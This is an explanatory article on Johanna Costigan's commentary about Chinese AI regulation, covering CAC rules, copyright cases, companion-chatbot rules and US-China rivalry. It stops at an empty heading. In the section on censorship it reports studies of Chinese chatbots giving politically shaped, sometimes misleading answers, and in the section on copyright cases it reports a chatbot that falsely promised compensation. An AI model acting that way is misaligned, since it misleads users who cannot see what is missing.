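# Johanna Costigan on Chinese AI policy and technology regulation

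## Who Costigan is, and the Chinese rules and regulators she writes about

Johanna M. Costigan is an American writer, editor and researcher who covers China's technology policy and its technological rivalry with the United States. She writes for Forbes, the online magazine ChinaFile and her own newsletter, The Long Game, among other outlets. Much of this work is about the rules Chinese regulators have issued since 2021 for algorithms, chatbots and AI-generated content.

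### Career and sources

Costigan writes in *Welcome to The Long Game* that she first stayed in China in 2012, when she went to Beijing as a high-school student to learn Mandarin. She graduated from Bard College in 2017 and spent the next two years as a fellow at NYU Shanghai, according to New America's *Johanna Costigan*, a profile from her time as a student at Oxford. At Oxford she took an MSc in Contemporary Chinese Studies. The pandemic ended her plans for fieldwork, so she wrote her dissertation on how Chinese social media users discussed the state's account of the Second World War.

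She then joined the Asia Society Policy Institute's Center for China Analysis as a Junior Fellow. Project Syndicate's *Johanna M. Costigan* lists her as a researcher there, alongside a commentary from March 2023. Her ChinaFile profile, last updated on 7 June 2023, lists the fellowship as a past position. By August 2024, when the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2024) interviewed her about AI policy, she was a regular contributor to Forbes and had started The Long Game that year.

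Johanna Costigan was Senior Editor at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's now-closed think tank, in October 2024, according to MacroPolo's *Johanna Costigan* (2024). She has also been Associate Director of Research at the Paulson Institute, covering biodiversity, green finance and conservation. She is now Editor-at-Large, and was formerly Managing Editor, of DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.

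Costigan reads Chinese, and much of her evidence consists of Chinese-language documents such as draft rules and official plans. She also uses court cases and, when she writes about American companies, their advertising and lobbying. In the last four months of 2025, she wrote in *The Long Game* about Hangzhou's courts and generative AI, a Chinese five-year plan, copyright, and draft rules for human-like chatbots. Most of this is commentary, in which she interprets a text or an event and argues from it. She does not usually measure how a rule affects companies or users, so her claims about effects need support from other evidence.

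### The CAC and how it makes rules

Most of the AI rules she discusses come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator. It began in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office and is now the executive arm of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, according to Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China*. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, has simultaneously been a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department. Besides deciding what may appear online, the CAC regulates cybersecurity, data security and privacy, as ChinaFile's *I. Meatspace* explains. Its AI rules reflect this mix and can include both a duty to promote official values and a duty to let users switch off personalised recommendations.

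According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the CAC regulates public-facing online algorithms and generative AI, while separate policies cover fields such as medicine and autonomous vehicles. A single law might eventually tie these together. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of presenting a draft AI law to the legislature. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* calls the CAC's rules up to that point "piecemeal", which fits, since the agency wrote three of them in about two years, each for a different part of the technology.

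| Rule | Draft for comment | Issued | In force | Bodies that issued it with the CAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation provisions | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Ministry of Public Security; State Administration for Market Regulation |
| Deep synthesis provisions | January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; Ministry of Public Security |
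| Interim Measures for generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | The same two ministries; the ministries of education and of science and technology; National Development and Reform Commission; National Radio and Television Administration |

The first of these shows how a draft becomes binding. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2021) translated the draft in *Translation*, the heading DigiChina uses for its English versions of Chinese rules. The public had until 26 September 2021 to comment. The CAC adopted a revised text at an office meeting on 16 November, and three other bodies then approved it. The heads of all four signed the order on 31 December, and the provisions took effect two months later.

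The legislature has no part in this procedure. China Justice Observer's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet-based Information Service* (2022) classes the CAC's second text as a "departmental rule", which ranks below statutes and State Council regulations. The lower rank makes such rules quick to write. The Interim Measures went from draft to legal force in about four months.

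Public comments and bargaining between agencies can change a draft substantially. Graham Webster lists the changes made to the draft algorithm recommendation provisions at the start of Toner, Creemers and Webster's *Translation* (2022), an English version of the final text. The market regulator joined the signatories, and the final text added a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic conduct, probably because that regulator wanted it. It also added protections for elderly users and a ban on algorithmically generated fake news, but dropped an explicit ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags", the labels platforms use to sort people and choose what to show them.

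### The algorithm recommendation provisions and the registry

The provisions cover five kinds of algorithm that supply information to users: those that personalise recommendations, rank items, filter searches, dispatch work, or generate and synthesise content. They apply to video feeds and to the systems that assign orders to delivery drivers.

Providers must stop unlawful information from spreading, delete it, keep records and report it to the authorities. They must also "uphold mainstream value orientations" and put suitable material where people will see it, on front pages, in lists of popular searches and in pop-up windows. Anyone who offers online news needs a permit.

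Other articles resemble consumer and labour law. Providers must tell users that they use an algorithm and explain its basic principles. They must let users turn personalisation off, and they may not charge customers unreasonably different prices based on their habits. Platforms that dispatch workers must protect those workers' pay and rest. The provisions also forbid recommendations that could lead to addiction in minors or encourage them to behave unsafely.

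The algorithm registry, the government database of filings about algorithms, comes from Articles 24 to 26. It applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", in other words services that could sway opinion or bring people together to act. The provisions do not define either phrase, which leaves the CAC considerable room to decide who must file. Filing works as follows:

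- Within 10 working days of starting a service, the provider submits its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it intends to make public.
- The CAC or its provincial office has 30 working days to respond. If the documents are complete, it must register the service, issue a filing number and publish the entry. If they are incomplete, it must refuse and give the reason.
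- The provider displays the number on its website or app, with a link to the public entry, and updates the filing within 10 working days of any change.

On paper, then, the registry is a check on whether the documents are complete, and the service may already be running when the provider files. The same providers must separately carry out a security assessment under other state regulations, and the authorities may also conduct their own, propose corrections and set a deadline. A provider that fails to file first faces a warning. If it refuses to fix the problem, or if the case is serious, the authorities can suspend its updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine, roughly $14,000, is trivial for a large platform, so suspension is the more serious threat.

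### The deep synthesis provisions

Chinese regulators define "deep synthesis" as the use of deep learning, virtual reality and similar techniques to create or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. Deepfakes were the obvious target, but the definition in AGORA's archived English text of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) also includes "question-and-answer dialogues". The CAC and its partners issued the provisions five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so China had binding rules for chatbots before most of the public had used one.

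These provisions regulate individual exchanges more closely than the earlier ones. Providers must verify users' real identities, for instance through a mobile phone number or identity card, before they can publish anything. They must review both user inputs and the system's output, by technical means or by hand, and keep logs. They must report any illegal or "negative" material they find, and can warn the user or close the account. No one may use the technology to make fake news or to "harm the image of the nation", and providers must act to dispel false information that has spread.

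All generated or edited content must carry a technical mark that does not interfere with its use. Content that might mislead the public, such as a cloned voice, a swapped face or text that imitates a human writer, also needs a clearly visible label. No one may remove the mark or the label. The CAC based its 2025 labelling rules on these requirements.

Providers of tools for editing faces or voices must prompt users to get the consent of the person shown. These tools need a security assessment, as do tools for generating other material that might involve national security or the nation's image. The filing duty also applies to the provider's "technical supporters", the companies that supply the underlying technology. App stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing, which gives the CAC another means of control if a developer ignores the registry.

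### The Interim Measures, from draft to final text

ChatGPT's success led the CAC to write a third set of rules. The April 2023 draft, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) in *Translation*, required generated content to be "true and accurate" and held providers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data. No developer could have complied in full, because a language model produces likely sequences of words, sometimes states falsehoods fluently, and is trained on more internet text than anyone could check.

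The final Interim Measures replaced these guarantees with duties to make an effort. *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, by Sun and Zeng, compares the two texts article by article. The draft required providers to *ensure* the authenticity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of training data, while the final version requires them to "take effective measures to improve" its quality. Likewise, they now have to work to make outputs more accurate and reliable. A false answer is no longer a breach in itself, and a regulator has to look at what the company did to prevent it.

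The final text also removed other burdens on providers. The draft had given them three months to make sure that a model would not generate the same illegal content again; the final text requires them to stop generating it, take it down and report it. The final text dropped the draft's own fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan but kept suspension of the service as a possible penalty. It also dropped a ban on profiling users from what they type, a change that helped companies at the expense of their customers.

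The Interim Measures are also narrower in scope, applying only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public are exempt. According to The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation*, news, publishing, film and the arts remain subject to separate and possibly tighter rules. Sun and Zeng note that the two earlier sets of provisions are not restricted to services offered to "the public", so a service outside the Interim Measures may still have duties under those provisions.

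Sun and Zeng think the CAC made such large concessions in response to comments from companies, including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, and from research institutes with ties to the industry ministry. The list of signatories supports their view. Seven agencies issued the final text, and the task of promoting AI went to bodies other than the CAC, such as the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner. New articles encourage innovation in algorithms and chips and call for "tolerant and cautious" supervision.

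The final version kept the political limits on content. Generated content must uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the party's official list of approved values, and this duty now applied to users as well as providers. MERICS, a German research institute on China, reads the result as flexibility for companies that compete with OpenAI, provided they solve a "political alignment problem" by finding technical means to keep their models' output within the party's information controls. A provider may therefore have much less excuse for a chatbot that discusses a forbidden subject than for one that gets a date wrong.

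The final text is stricter than the draft in a few places. It covers foreign services that people in China can use, and Article 20 lets the CAC ask other agencies to block those that do not comply. OpenAI did not accept registrations from China, but soon after ChatGPT's release, sellers offered logins for it on the shopping site Taobao. During an inspection, providers must account for the sources, scale and types of their training data, their annotation rules and their algorithms. Sun and Zeng take this to mean handing over the data and algorithms themselves, whereas the draft called for descriptions.

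Services offered to the public that could sway opinion or mobilise people must also complete the existing security assessment and registry filing. By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the Interim Measures took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and "received approval" to offer generative AI to the public. The word "approval" suggests something closer to a licence than to the completeness check in the 2022 provisions. Sun and Zeng are careful on this point because the report did not specify whether all eleven had to file or some did so as a precaution.

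## Chatbots, AI-generated content and censorship

Costigan values the protection that China's AI rules give to people whose faces or creative work AI companies might exploit, but she objects where the same rules make censorship easier. In *Copyrighting, Right*, Costigan (2025) describes the rules as containing "both productive protections and worrying overreach". The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations introduced its August 2024 interview with her by asking who owns a work that an artist designs with AI. Her later writing examines that question through Chinese court cases.

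### Copyright and the courts

In *Every Great Tech Hub Needs Regulation* (September 2025), Costigan writes that Hangzhou's courts "are trying to keep generative AI in line" while encouraging its local development. Hangzhou is home to Alibaba and DeepSeek, so its judges rule on an industry that matters to the city's economy. A few weeks earlier, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court had issued guidance on intellectual property in AI. MLex's *Hangzhou court's new guidelines target IP challenges in AI development* (2025) reports that the guidance calls for clear standards on copyright, trade secrets and ethical limits, and warns against using "technological neutrality" to justify ignoring risks to the public.

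The Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes, had already ruled against an AI platform that let users generate images and train LoRAs, small add-ons that teach an image model to reproduce a particular character or style. One LoRA reproduced Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. According to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025), the court announced in February 2025 that it had found the platform liable for contributing to copyright infringement. It ordered the company to stop and to pay 30,000 yuan, about $4,000.

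The same court was more lenient about a false answer. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and got the wrong campus address. The chatbot repeated the error, promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and invited the user to sue. The user sued, and the court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Ivy Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that Chinese courts now ask whether the developer was at fault, an approach aligned with the Interim Measures.

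*Copyrighting, Right*, which Costigan wrote for the print magazine Kernel and republished in December 2025, covers cases from two other cities. In the first, a man named Li made pictures of a woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and another user, Liu, reposted them without crediting him. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that the pictures were original works under China's Copyright Law. It ordered Liu to apologise and pay Li 500 yuan, a tenth of what he had asked for.

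Ge Zhu, a judge who heard the case, later explained the court's thinking at a public event. She said that recognising Li as the author would encourage people to use AI tools and so help developers profit. She also argued that if copyright covered only art made without AI, people would hide their use of it.

In the second case, which also involved Ultraman, the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled in February 2024 that an image-generating service was liable for producing the character when a user asked for it. Costigan connects this ruling with the Interim Measures' emphasis on providers' responsibility. She also praises the Interim Measures for requiring companies to respect intellectual property when they collect training data, the issue in The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI.

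Costigan concludes that China has built a large AI industry without giving up copyright protection "for the little guy", and that American lawmakers should take a closer look. Her two cases only partly support this, because Li is a copyright lawyer who works on AI and the Guangzhou plaintiff was a company with exclusive Chinese rights to a famous character. Neither case shows how an illustrator without a lawyer would fare. Wolters Kluwer's *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?* adds that the Guangzhou court reduced the damages and gave great weight to AI's strategic importance.

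Chinese law may also be less settled than Costigan suggests when she contrasts it with American law. If users can own AI-generated pictures, courts must decide whether AI companies owe them compensation for training on those pictures. The Strategist's *China’s short-sighted AI regulation* argues that this makes a revision of copyright law "all but inevitable".

### Deepfakes, rumours and labels

Costigan is similarly divided about the deep synthesis provisions. She welcomes the rule that tools for altering a real person's face or voice must prompt users to inform that person, though she sees it as a reminder to think twice rather than a ban. The rule is somewhat stricter than her summary, since the tools must also prompt users to get the person's consent.

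Costigan objects to the ban on spreading "rumors" because the authorities decide what counts as one. In principle, the ban could cover both a faked photograph of a disaster and an accurate report that officials dislike. In 2018, the CAC set up a Rumor Refutation Platform, where people can report rumors and whoever spreads them.

After an earthquake in Tibet, social media users shared a fake AI-generated photograph of a child under rubble. Li criticised the sharing of such images and cited the draft labelling rules of September 2024. The CAC released the final rules and a mandatory technical standard on 14 March 2025, and both took effect on 1 September, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*.

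Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content* describes the two kinds of label the rules require. An explicit label is text, sound or a graphic that users can clearly perceive, and it must also appear in files they download or export. An implicit label is data embedded in the file, which users cannot easily notice but software can read.

The labeling system is limited by design. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* explains that, to keep costs down, the rules have the embedded label record only the most recent platform that distributed the file. The rules also do not require platforms to run AI detectors. They rely on users to declare AI content and on platforms to identify some of the rest, so a person who removes the label and does not declare the content may avoid detection.

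### Companion chatbots and children

On 27 December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for anthropomorphic AI, meaning services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional bond with users. Costigan's *Use Generative AI; Don't Let It (Ab)use You*, written the same day, presents the draft as an attempt to tackle "addiction" to "human-like" products.

Foreign cases helped prompt the draft. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Chinese policy discussions often cite Character.AI, an American chatbot company that a mother sued after her teenage son's suicide. A Chinese standards body then listed dependence on human-like AI as a risk in its September 2025 safety framework. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites some domestic evidence too, a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 percent said they only wanted to chat with AI, not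 real people.

According to Insurance Journal's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025), the draft required services to tell users at login, every two hours and whenever they showed signs of overdependence that they were dealing with AI. Like the Interim Measures, it also required services to uphold "core socialist values".

Costigan returned to the protection of minors on 16 February 2026 with *Which Internet Keeps Kids Safer?*, which compares China with the United States, where attention to social media companies' duties has been belated. China acted earlier, and the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone reports that the CAC introduced a "youth mode" on major video, livestreaming and gaming platforms in 2019, with limits on screen time and spending. In 2024 the CAC extended the mode to devices such as children's watches.

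The CAC also uses minors mode to promote content it considers positive. ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, argues in *China's Minors Mode* (2025) that a similar American rule would violate the rights of online services and their users, but that other parts of the Chinese approach could inform American policy.

The CAC and four other bodies issued the final anthropomorphic AI rules on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They apply only to services that offer "sustained emotional interaction". Tech Jacks Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance* describes this scope as much narrower than the draft's, since the final text leaves out customer-service bots and productivity tools.

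### What the maker of a companion chatbot must do

Suppose a Hangzhou start-up launches an app in which users design a companion with a name, a face and a voice. The companion sends them texts, voice messages and pictures. *Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) goes through the anthropomorphic AI rules article by article. The table combines the duties in those rules with duties from earlier ones.

| Stage | What the start-up must do | Source of the duty |
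|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Respect intellectual property and work to improve the quality of the data | Interim Measures |
| Before launch | File its algorithm in the registry if the service could sway public opinion | Algorithm recommendation provisions; Interim Measures |
| Before launch | Pass a security assessment in eight areas, including training data and the protection of minors and the elderly | Anthropomorphic AI rules |
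| Sign-up | Verify users' identities before they can publish anything | Deep synthesis provisions |
| Sign-up | Use effective technical measures to identify minors | Anthropomorphic AI rules |
| Designing the companion | Avoid "excessively pandering to users", emotional manipulation and any aim of replacing users' social lives | Anthropomorphic AI rules |
| Sending voice messages and pictures | Add visible or audible labels and embedded ones | Labelling rules |
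| When a user leaves | Offer an easy way out, and not prolong the conversation to stop the user from going | Anthropomorphic AI rules |

The start-up must repeat the security assessment after a major technical change, or when it passes one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It may also need an ethics review. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, notes that separate measures from March 2026 require expert review of some high-risk AI that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health.

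If a 13-year-old signs up, the app may not offer a virtual girlfriend or any other close virtual relationship, even with a parent's permission. The ban covers everyone under 18 and includes virtual relatives, as Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports. Because the child is under 14, the start-up needs a parent's consent to offer anything milder. It must also provide a minors mode in which parents can limit spending, block characters and receive safety alerts.

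Any adult who chats for more than two hours without a break must get a reminder. If the system detects that she is becoming dependent, it must show a pop-up warning. If she says she is about to kill herself, the company must intervene and promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact. To do this, it has to monitor intimate conversations and know whom to call, so the rule protects users but reduces their privacy.

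Fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and up to 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes actual harm. Regulators can also suspend the service. The largest companies chose to withdraw companion features, although the fines alone would hardly worry them. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its companion service on 30 June 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao had announced they would withdraw user-made companions before the rules took effect. Some users publicly mourned characters modelled on dead relatives, while some parents were relieved.

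The closures show that the rules affected companies' behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that users are safer. Doubao, which has about 345 million monthly users, gave people three months to move their data to Maoxiang, a sister app for companions. Roeingh found that Maoxiang's privacy policy says only that it "may" require age verification, and that minors can get around identity checks by using someone else's ID. Teenagers can therefore evade the ban on virtual partners for minors.

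### AI slop and the censorship of chatbots

Costigan writes in *Will Beijing Win its War Against AI Slop?* (26 February 2026) that AI-generated content is "by nature in tension with a controlled cyberspace". "Slop" is low-quality material that people mass-produce with AI. The tension she describes involves both the volume of material and its political content, and the evidence for each differs.

The volume of AI-generated content is hard to control. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* reports that the CAC announced a crackdown before the 2026 Lunar New Year. It had removed more than 540,000 pieces of illicit AI content from Douyin, WeChat and Weibo and acted against over 13,000 accounts. At about the same time, ByteDance's new video generator, Seedance 2.0, was attracting users with watermark-free downloads. This shows demand for AI video that does not look AI-generated.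 The missing watermark does not prove a breach of the labelling rules, because the files may still contain an embedded label.

People also have a financial motive to produce slop. In *AI generated content regulation*, Toh recounts a viral story about a couple who supposedly earned over 2 million yuan a year from AI-written WeChat articles. Within days, Tencent banned accounts that worked this way.

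The head of the CAC's technology bureau, assessing his own agency's policy, says labelling has spread quickly and left noticeably less room for disinformation. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* gives a more cautious account, in which regulators tolerate some non-compliance and limit it with recurring campaigns. The number of deletions fits either account, because a large number can mean effective enforcement or a large supply of unlabelled content.

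Chinese companies have had more success controlling what their chatbots say about politics. *Inside the Black Box* (2026) describes a study in which Stanford and Princeton researchers asked four Chinese and five American models 145 politically sensitive questions, and repeated the experiment more than 100 times. DeepSeek's answers were inaccurate 22 percent of the time, while no American model exceeded 10 percent.

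The censorship also applies to foreign users. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests of DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen using over 100 prompts on about 30 topics. Questions in English, French and Japanese produced almost the same refusals and official positions as questions in Mandarin. DeepSeek refused most often and did so openly. Ernie and Qwen gave longer answers that were sometimes completely misleading, which may be worse than a refusal for a reader who does not know that anything is missing.

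These results count against the words "by nature". A company can shape every answer its chatbot gives, whereas social media censors have to police posts by millions of people. The Party also worried about losing control before chatbots appeared. The Carnegie Endowment traces the rules on recommendation algorithms to Toutiao, a news app whose automated selection of stories threatened the Party's ability to set a single narrative.

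Control weakens when people run a model on their own computers. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) tried a small downloadable version of DeepSeek's R1 on a laptop. It answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre and the repression of Uyghurs, but declined to say whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad. It answered the same question about Donald Trump. DeepSeek made these small versions by adding R1's knowledge to existing Qwen and Llama models, so the difference may come partly from the underlying model, not only from the lack of an online filter.

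Censorship did not stop people abroad from trying DeepSeek, whose app topped app-store charts that same month. Downloads measure curiosity better than lasting use, but they suggest that many people did not see the chatbot's refusals to answer political questions as a reason to avoid it. The China Media Project sees a danger in this, and its report *Guided Intelligence* discusses Chinese models as a possible "Trojan horse" for propaganda abroad.

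### Whom the rules serve

Costigan's other main claim, stated in the title *Every Great Tech Hub Needs Regulation*, is that regulation and local AI development can go together. In *China's censors back down on generative AI*, MERICS notes that Chinese internet companies built a thriving digital economy while complying with censorship and even assisting it. This precedent shows that regulation and development can coexist, but not that regulation helped.

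The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) argues that the Interim Measures and various local AI laws "offer little protective value to the Chinese public". She thinks they mainly serve to assure the industry that the state supports its growth and to coordinate the companies and agencies involved. In *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, she notes that the CAC cleared eight companies, including Baidu and SenseTime, to launch chatbots within two weeks of the Interim Measures taking effect.

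If Zhang is right, regulation and development coexist because developers have to do little to comply. Some of Costigan's own evidence fits this view. Judge Zhu justified Li's copyright partly by its benefits to AI companies, and courts awarded small sums in the cases above. The Hangzhou court also left the user to bear the consequences of a chatbot's false answer.

Other evidence favours Costigan. The courts held two platforms liable for Ultraman images, and the Interim Measures require companies to be able to account for their training data.

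The rules on anthropomorphic AI, which came two years after Zhang's article, are the clearest exception to her argument. Roeingh cites an estimate that China's market for AI companions was worth roughly 50 billion yuan in 2025, and forecasters expected it to more than double by 2027. The CAC restricted it anyway, and three of the country's largest AI platforms withdrew popular features. MERICS had observed that Beijing does not protect a platform's business model when it is likely to lead to addiction or scandal.

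The companion rules may have motives beyond concern for users. Observers have linked them to China's falling birth rate, since officials may fear that virtual partners will replace real ones. The state appears most willing to place burdens on AI companies when harm to users coincides with a problem of its own. Users with other complaints, such as the person who received the wrong campus address, have had less help.

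## Competition between the United States and China

Costigan was writing about technological rivalry before the CAC issued its first rules on algorithms. She objected mainly to how Americans described it then. By 2025 she was judging which country was ahead in the practical use of AI.

### The "tech war" of 2019

Costigan (2019), in *Tech War, Faux War*, criticised American politicians and journalists for describing competition with China in military terms. Columbia University's Journal of International Affairs published the essay that December, while she was a master's student at Oxford. She quoted Vice President Mike Pence, who had accused Chinese security agencies of the "wholesale theft of American technology", and argued that much of the American media had since adopted his suspicion of China.

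Costigan's main example was a Bloomberg article that split the contest into eight rounds and gave four to each country. Two of America's wins, in chips and talent, concerned its ability to develop ideas and train people, and the other two concerned money. The article implied that China owed its wins to its huge population. She saw this as part of a long American habit of explaining Chinese success by theft or size. She wanted reporters to ask how Chinese companies managed to innovate under an increasingly heavy-handed party-state.

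Her own rebuttal also relied on size. She argued that China's 1.5 billion mobile internet users, compared with fewer than 500 million in America, mattered more than American consumers' greater spending power. But she shifted attention from who invents a technology to how many people use it, a question she returned to four years later.

In the essay, Costigan also argued on economic grounds against a technological cold war. Western countries could shun the Soviet bloc at little cost to themselves, she wrote, but the American and Chinese economies are both so large that a break between them would hurt the whole world. She thought both governments mainly wanted to boost their own economies. This underrates security as a motive. The US government had restricted exports to the telecoms company Huawei that May, partly on security grounds, and the essay does not discuss these restrictions.

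### Jeffrey Ding and the "diffusion deficit"

In 2023 Costigan interviewed Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, for ChinaFile. In her introduction, she repeated the concern of her 2019 essay, writing that "beating China" in science and technology had become a key driver of American government and had helped to motivate the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip-making. The claims about China's technology in the rest of the interview are Ding's.

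Ding distinguishes a country's ability to produce breakthroughs that are new to the world, which he calls innovation capacity, from its ability to spread them through the economy, which he calls diffusion capacity. In the late nineteenth century, the best American students went to Germany to study, and other countries led in fields such as chemical engineering. But American firms were better at applying the new methods across many industries, an advantage that a ranking by Nobel Prizes would not have shown, and the United States became the leading economic power.

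He later told the Sinica Podcast that leadership depends on the links between a country's "Silicon Valleys" and its "Iowa Cities" (Kuo 2025, *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*). He thinks the most important institutions are those that train many ordinary engineers to use a new technology.

The article they discussed, Ding's *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024), argues that assessments of national power should give diffusion more weight. Innovation is easier to measure than diffusion because governments and researchers already track research spending, patents and publications. In the interview, Ding mentions one indicator of diffusion, the share of AI papers with at least one author from a university and one from industry, which is very low in China compared with Europe and the United States.

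Ding says a country has a diffusion deficit when it ranks much lower on diffusion than on innovation, and that China has one. He concludes that the American consensus "significantly overstates" China's capability. He gives the example of an Australian Strategic Policy Institute study that put China ahead of the United States in 37 of 44 technologies. All 44 comparisons concerned innovation, and Ding doubts the result even as a measure of innovation.

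Costigan objected that American research once spread quickly because universities worked closely with business, so China's close ties between government and industry might have the same effect. Ding replied that the Chinese government is a bottleneck. Much research takes place in state institutes, and the law makes it harder than in America to turn a university discovery into a company. But joint papers capture only one way technology spreads. For example, a factory can adopt AI by buying cheap software from Alibaba, without involving a professor.

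### Deals and jobs

Costigan's newsletter piece on the Trump administration's economic policy, *Trump's Limitless Transactionalism* (16 August 2025), is subtitled "Out with economic security, in with 'little deals!'" Chip policy that year gives this complaint some support. In April 2025 the administration halted exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American limits. Three months later it assured the company that sales could resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It is hard to see how the chip could have become safe to sell in that time.

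The other piece was *AI is Not Bringing Another "China Shock"* (31 August), whose subtitle tells readers to "stop assuming young Americans are helpless". Economists use "China shock" to mean the heavy job losses that some American workers and towns suffered as trade with China grew in the 2000s. Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock* describes an AI shock to white-collar workers as only potential so far, though a number of economists have drawn worrying parallels.

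David Autor, an economist known for his research on the China shock, partly supports Costigan's title. In remarks published by Fortune (2026), he said that American companies experienced Chinese competition as a pure loss because someone else was charging much less, but that many of them will experience AI as a gain in productivity. He still expects AI to displace workers, and a company that profits from replacing staff has an incentive to continue. The AI shock may therefore differ from the China shock without being milder. The damage from Chinese trade also surprised most economists, which is a reason to distrust confident forecasts in either direction.

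### Is China ahead in using AI?

On 5 November 2025 Costigan published *China Is Beating Trump In The Race To Deploy Real-World AI*, subtitled "America gets one busy CEO; China gets a five-year plan." She had previously objected to talk of a tech war, but her headline described a race, although one to put AI to use.

The headline seems to contradict Ding, who had found that China was weak at this. Part of the difference is that Ding ranks countries on their capacity to spread technology of all kinds, which depends on institutions that change slowly, while Costigan's headline compares two governments' efforts to deploy a single technology. China could be ahead in those efforts and still have the deficit Ding describes.

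China's effort had certainly grown by then. In late August 2025 the State Council published its "AI+" plan to spread AI through six areas, from scientific research to public administration. The Carnegie Endowment reports a target of deploying AI applications across 90 percent of large parts of the economy within five years. ChinaTalk's *China's New AI Plan* notes that the Trump administration had released its own AI Action Plan 34 days earlier, and that both documents are high-level guidance for ministries and departments to carry out. Costigan's contrast between a plan and a "busy CEO" therefore exaggerates the difference.

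A commentary in Fortune (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which ranked the United States 24th for AI adoption, at 28.3 percent, behind Singapore at 61 percent and the United Arab Emirates at 54 percent. The US ranking is poor for the country that builds the most powerful models, but it does not show that China did better.

The evidence for China is strongest in factories. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* counts 2,027,200 factory robots in operation there in 2024, against 393,700 in the United States. But China has about four times as many people, so its lead per person is much smaller, and many factory robots repeat fixed movements with little or no AI. Newer machines are also spreading quickly. UBTECH reportedly built its first Walker S2 humanoid robot at a plant in Liuzhou in June 2025 and its thousandth that December, according to Harvard D3.

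Harvard D3 also reports that AI deployment in China remains concentrated in Beijing and Shanghai. Ding had warned about this pattern in a passage Costigan read back to him, which urged analysts to look beyond Huawei and first-tier cities. The figures show that China uses many robots and that its government now treats diffusion as a priority, but not that the deficit has closed.

Costigan and Ding may still disagree about the state's role. Her subtitle presents a five-year plan as China's advantage, while Ding blames the remnants of central planning for slow diffusion. The AI+ plan will test both views if someone measures productivity as well as the number of deployments, since local officials with a 90 percent target can install AI systems that nobody needs.

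### The case for chip controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Costigan has said little about the policy. In the ChinaFile interview, she quoted the Biden administration's description of the controls as "narrowly focused on technology that could tilt the military balance" and asked Ding what he thought. Ding's criticisms of the controls are not necessarily hers. No title in *The Long Game* from August 2025 to March 2026 mentions chip controls or DeepSeek.

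Supporters of the controls base their case on the link between computing power and AI. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains the assumption behind the 2022 rules as a simple equation in which performance equals chip quality multiplied by quantity. The rules therefore set thresholds for a chip's processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. American companies could still sell less advanced products, an approach known as "small yard, high fence".

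The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) judged that China could not develop its own equivalents of the chips it had lost access to in the short term, because the United States dominated both chip design and the tools for making advanced semiconductors.

The argument is strongest for people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, to arrive soon. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how policymakers came to believe that AGI was imminent and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. If those policymakers are right, a delay of even a few months could be worth the lost sales.

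### The case against

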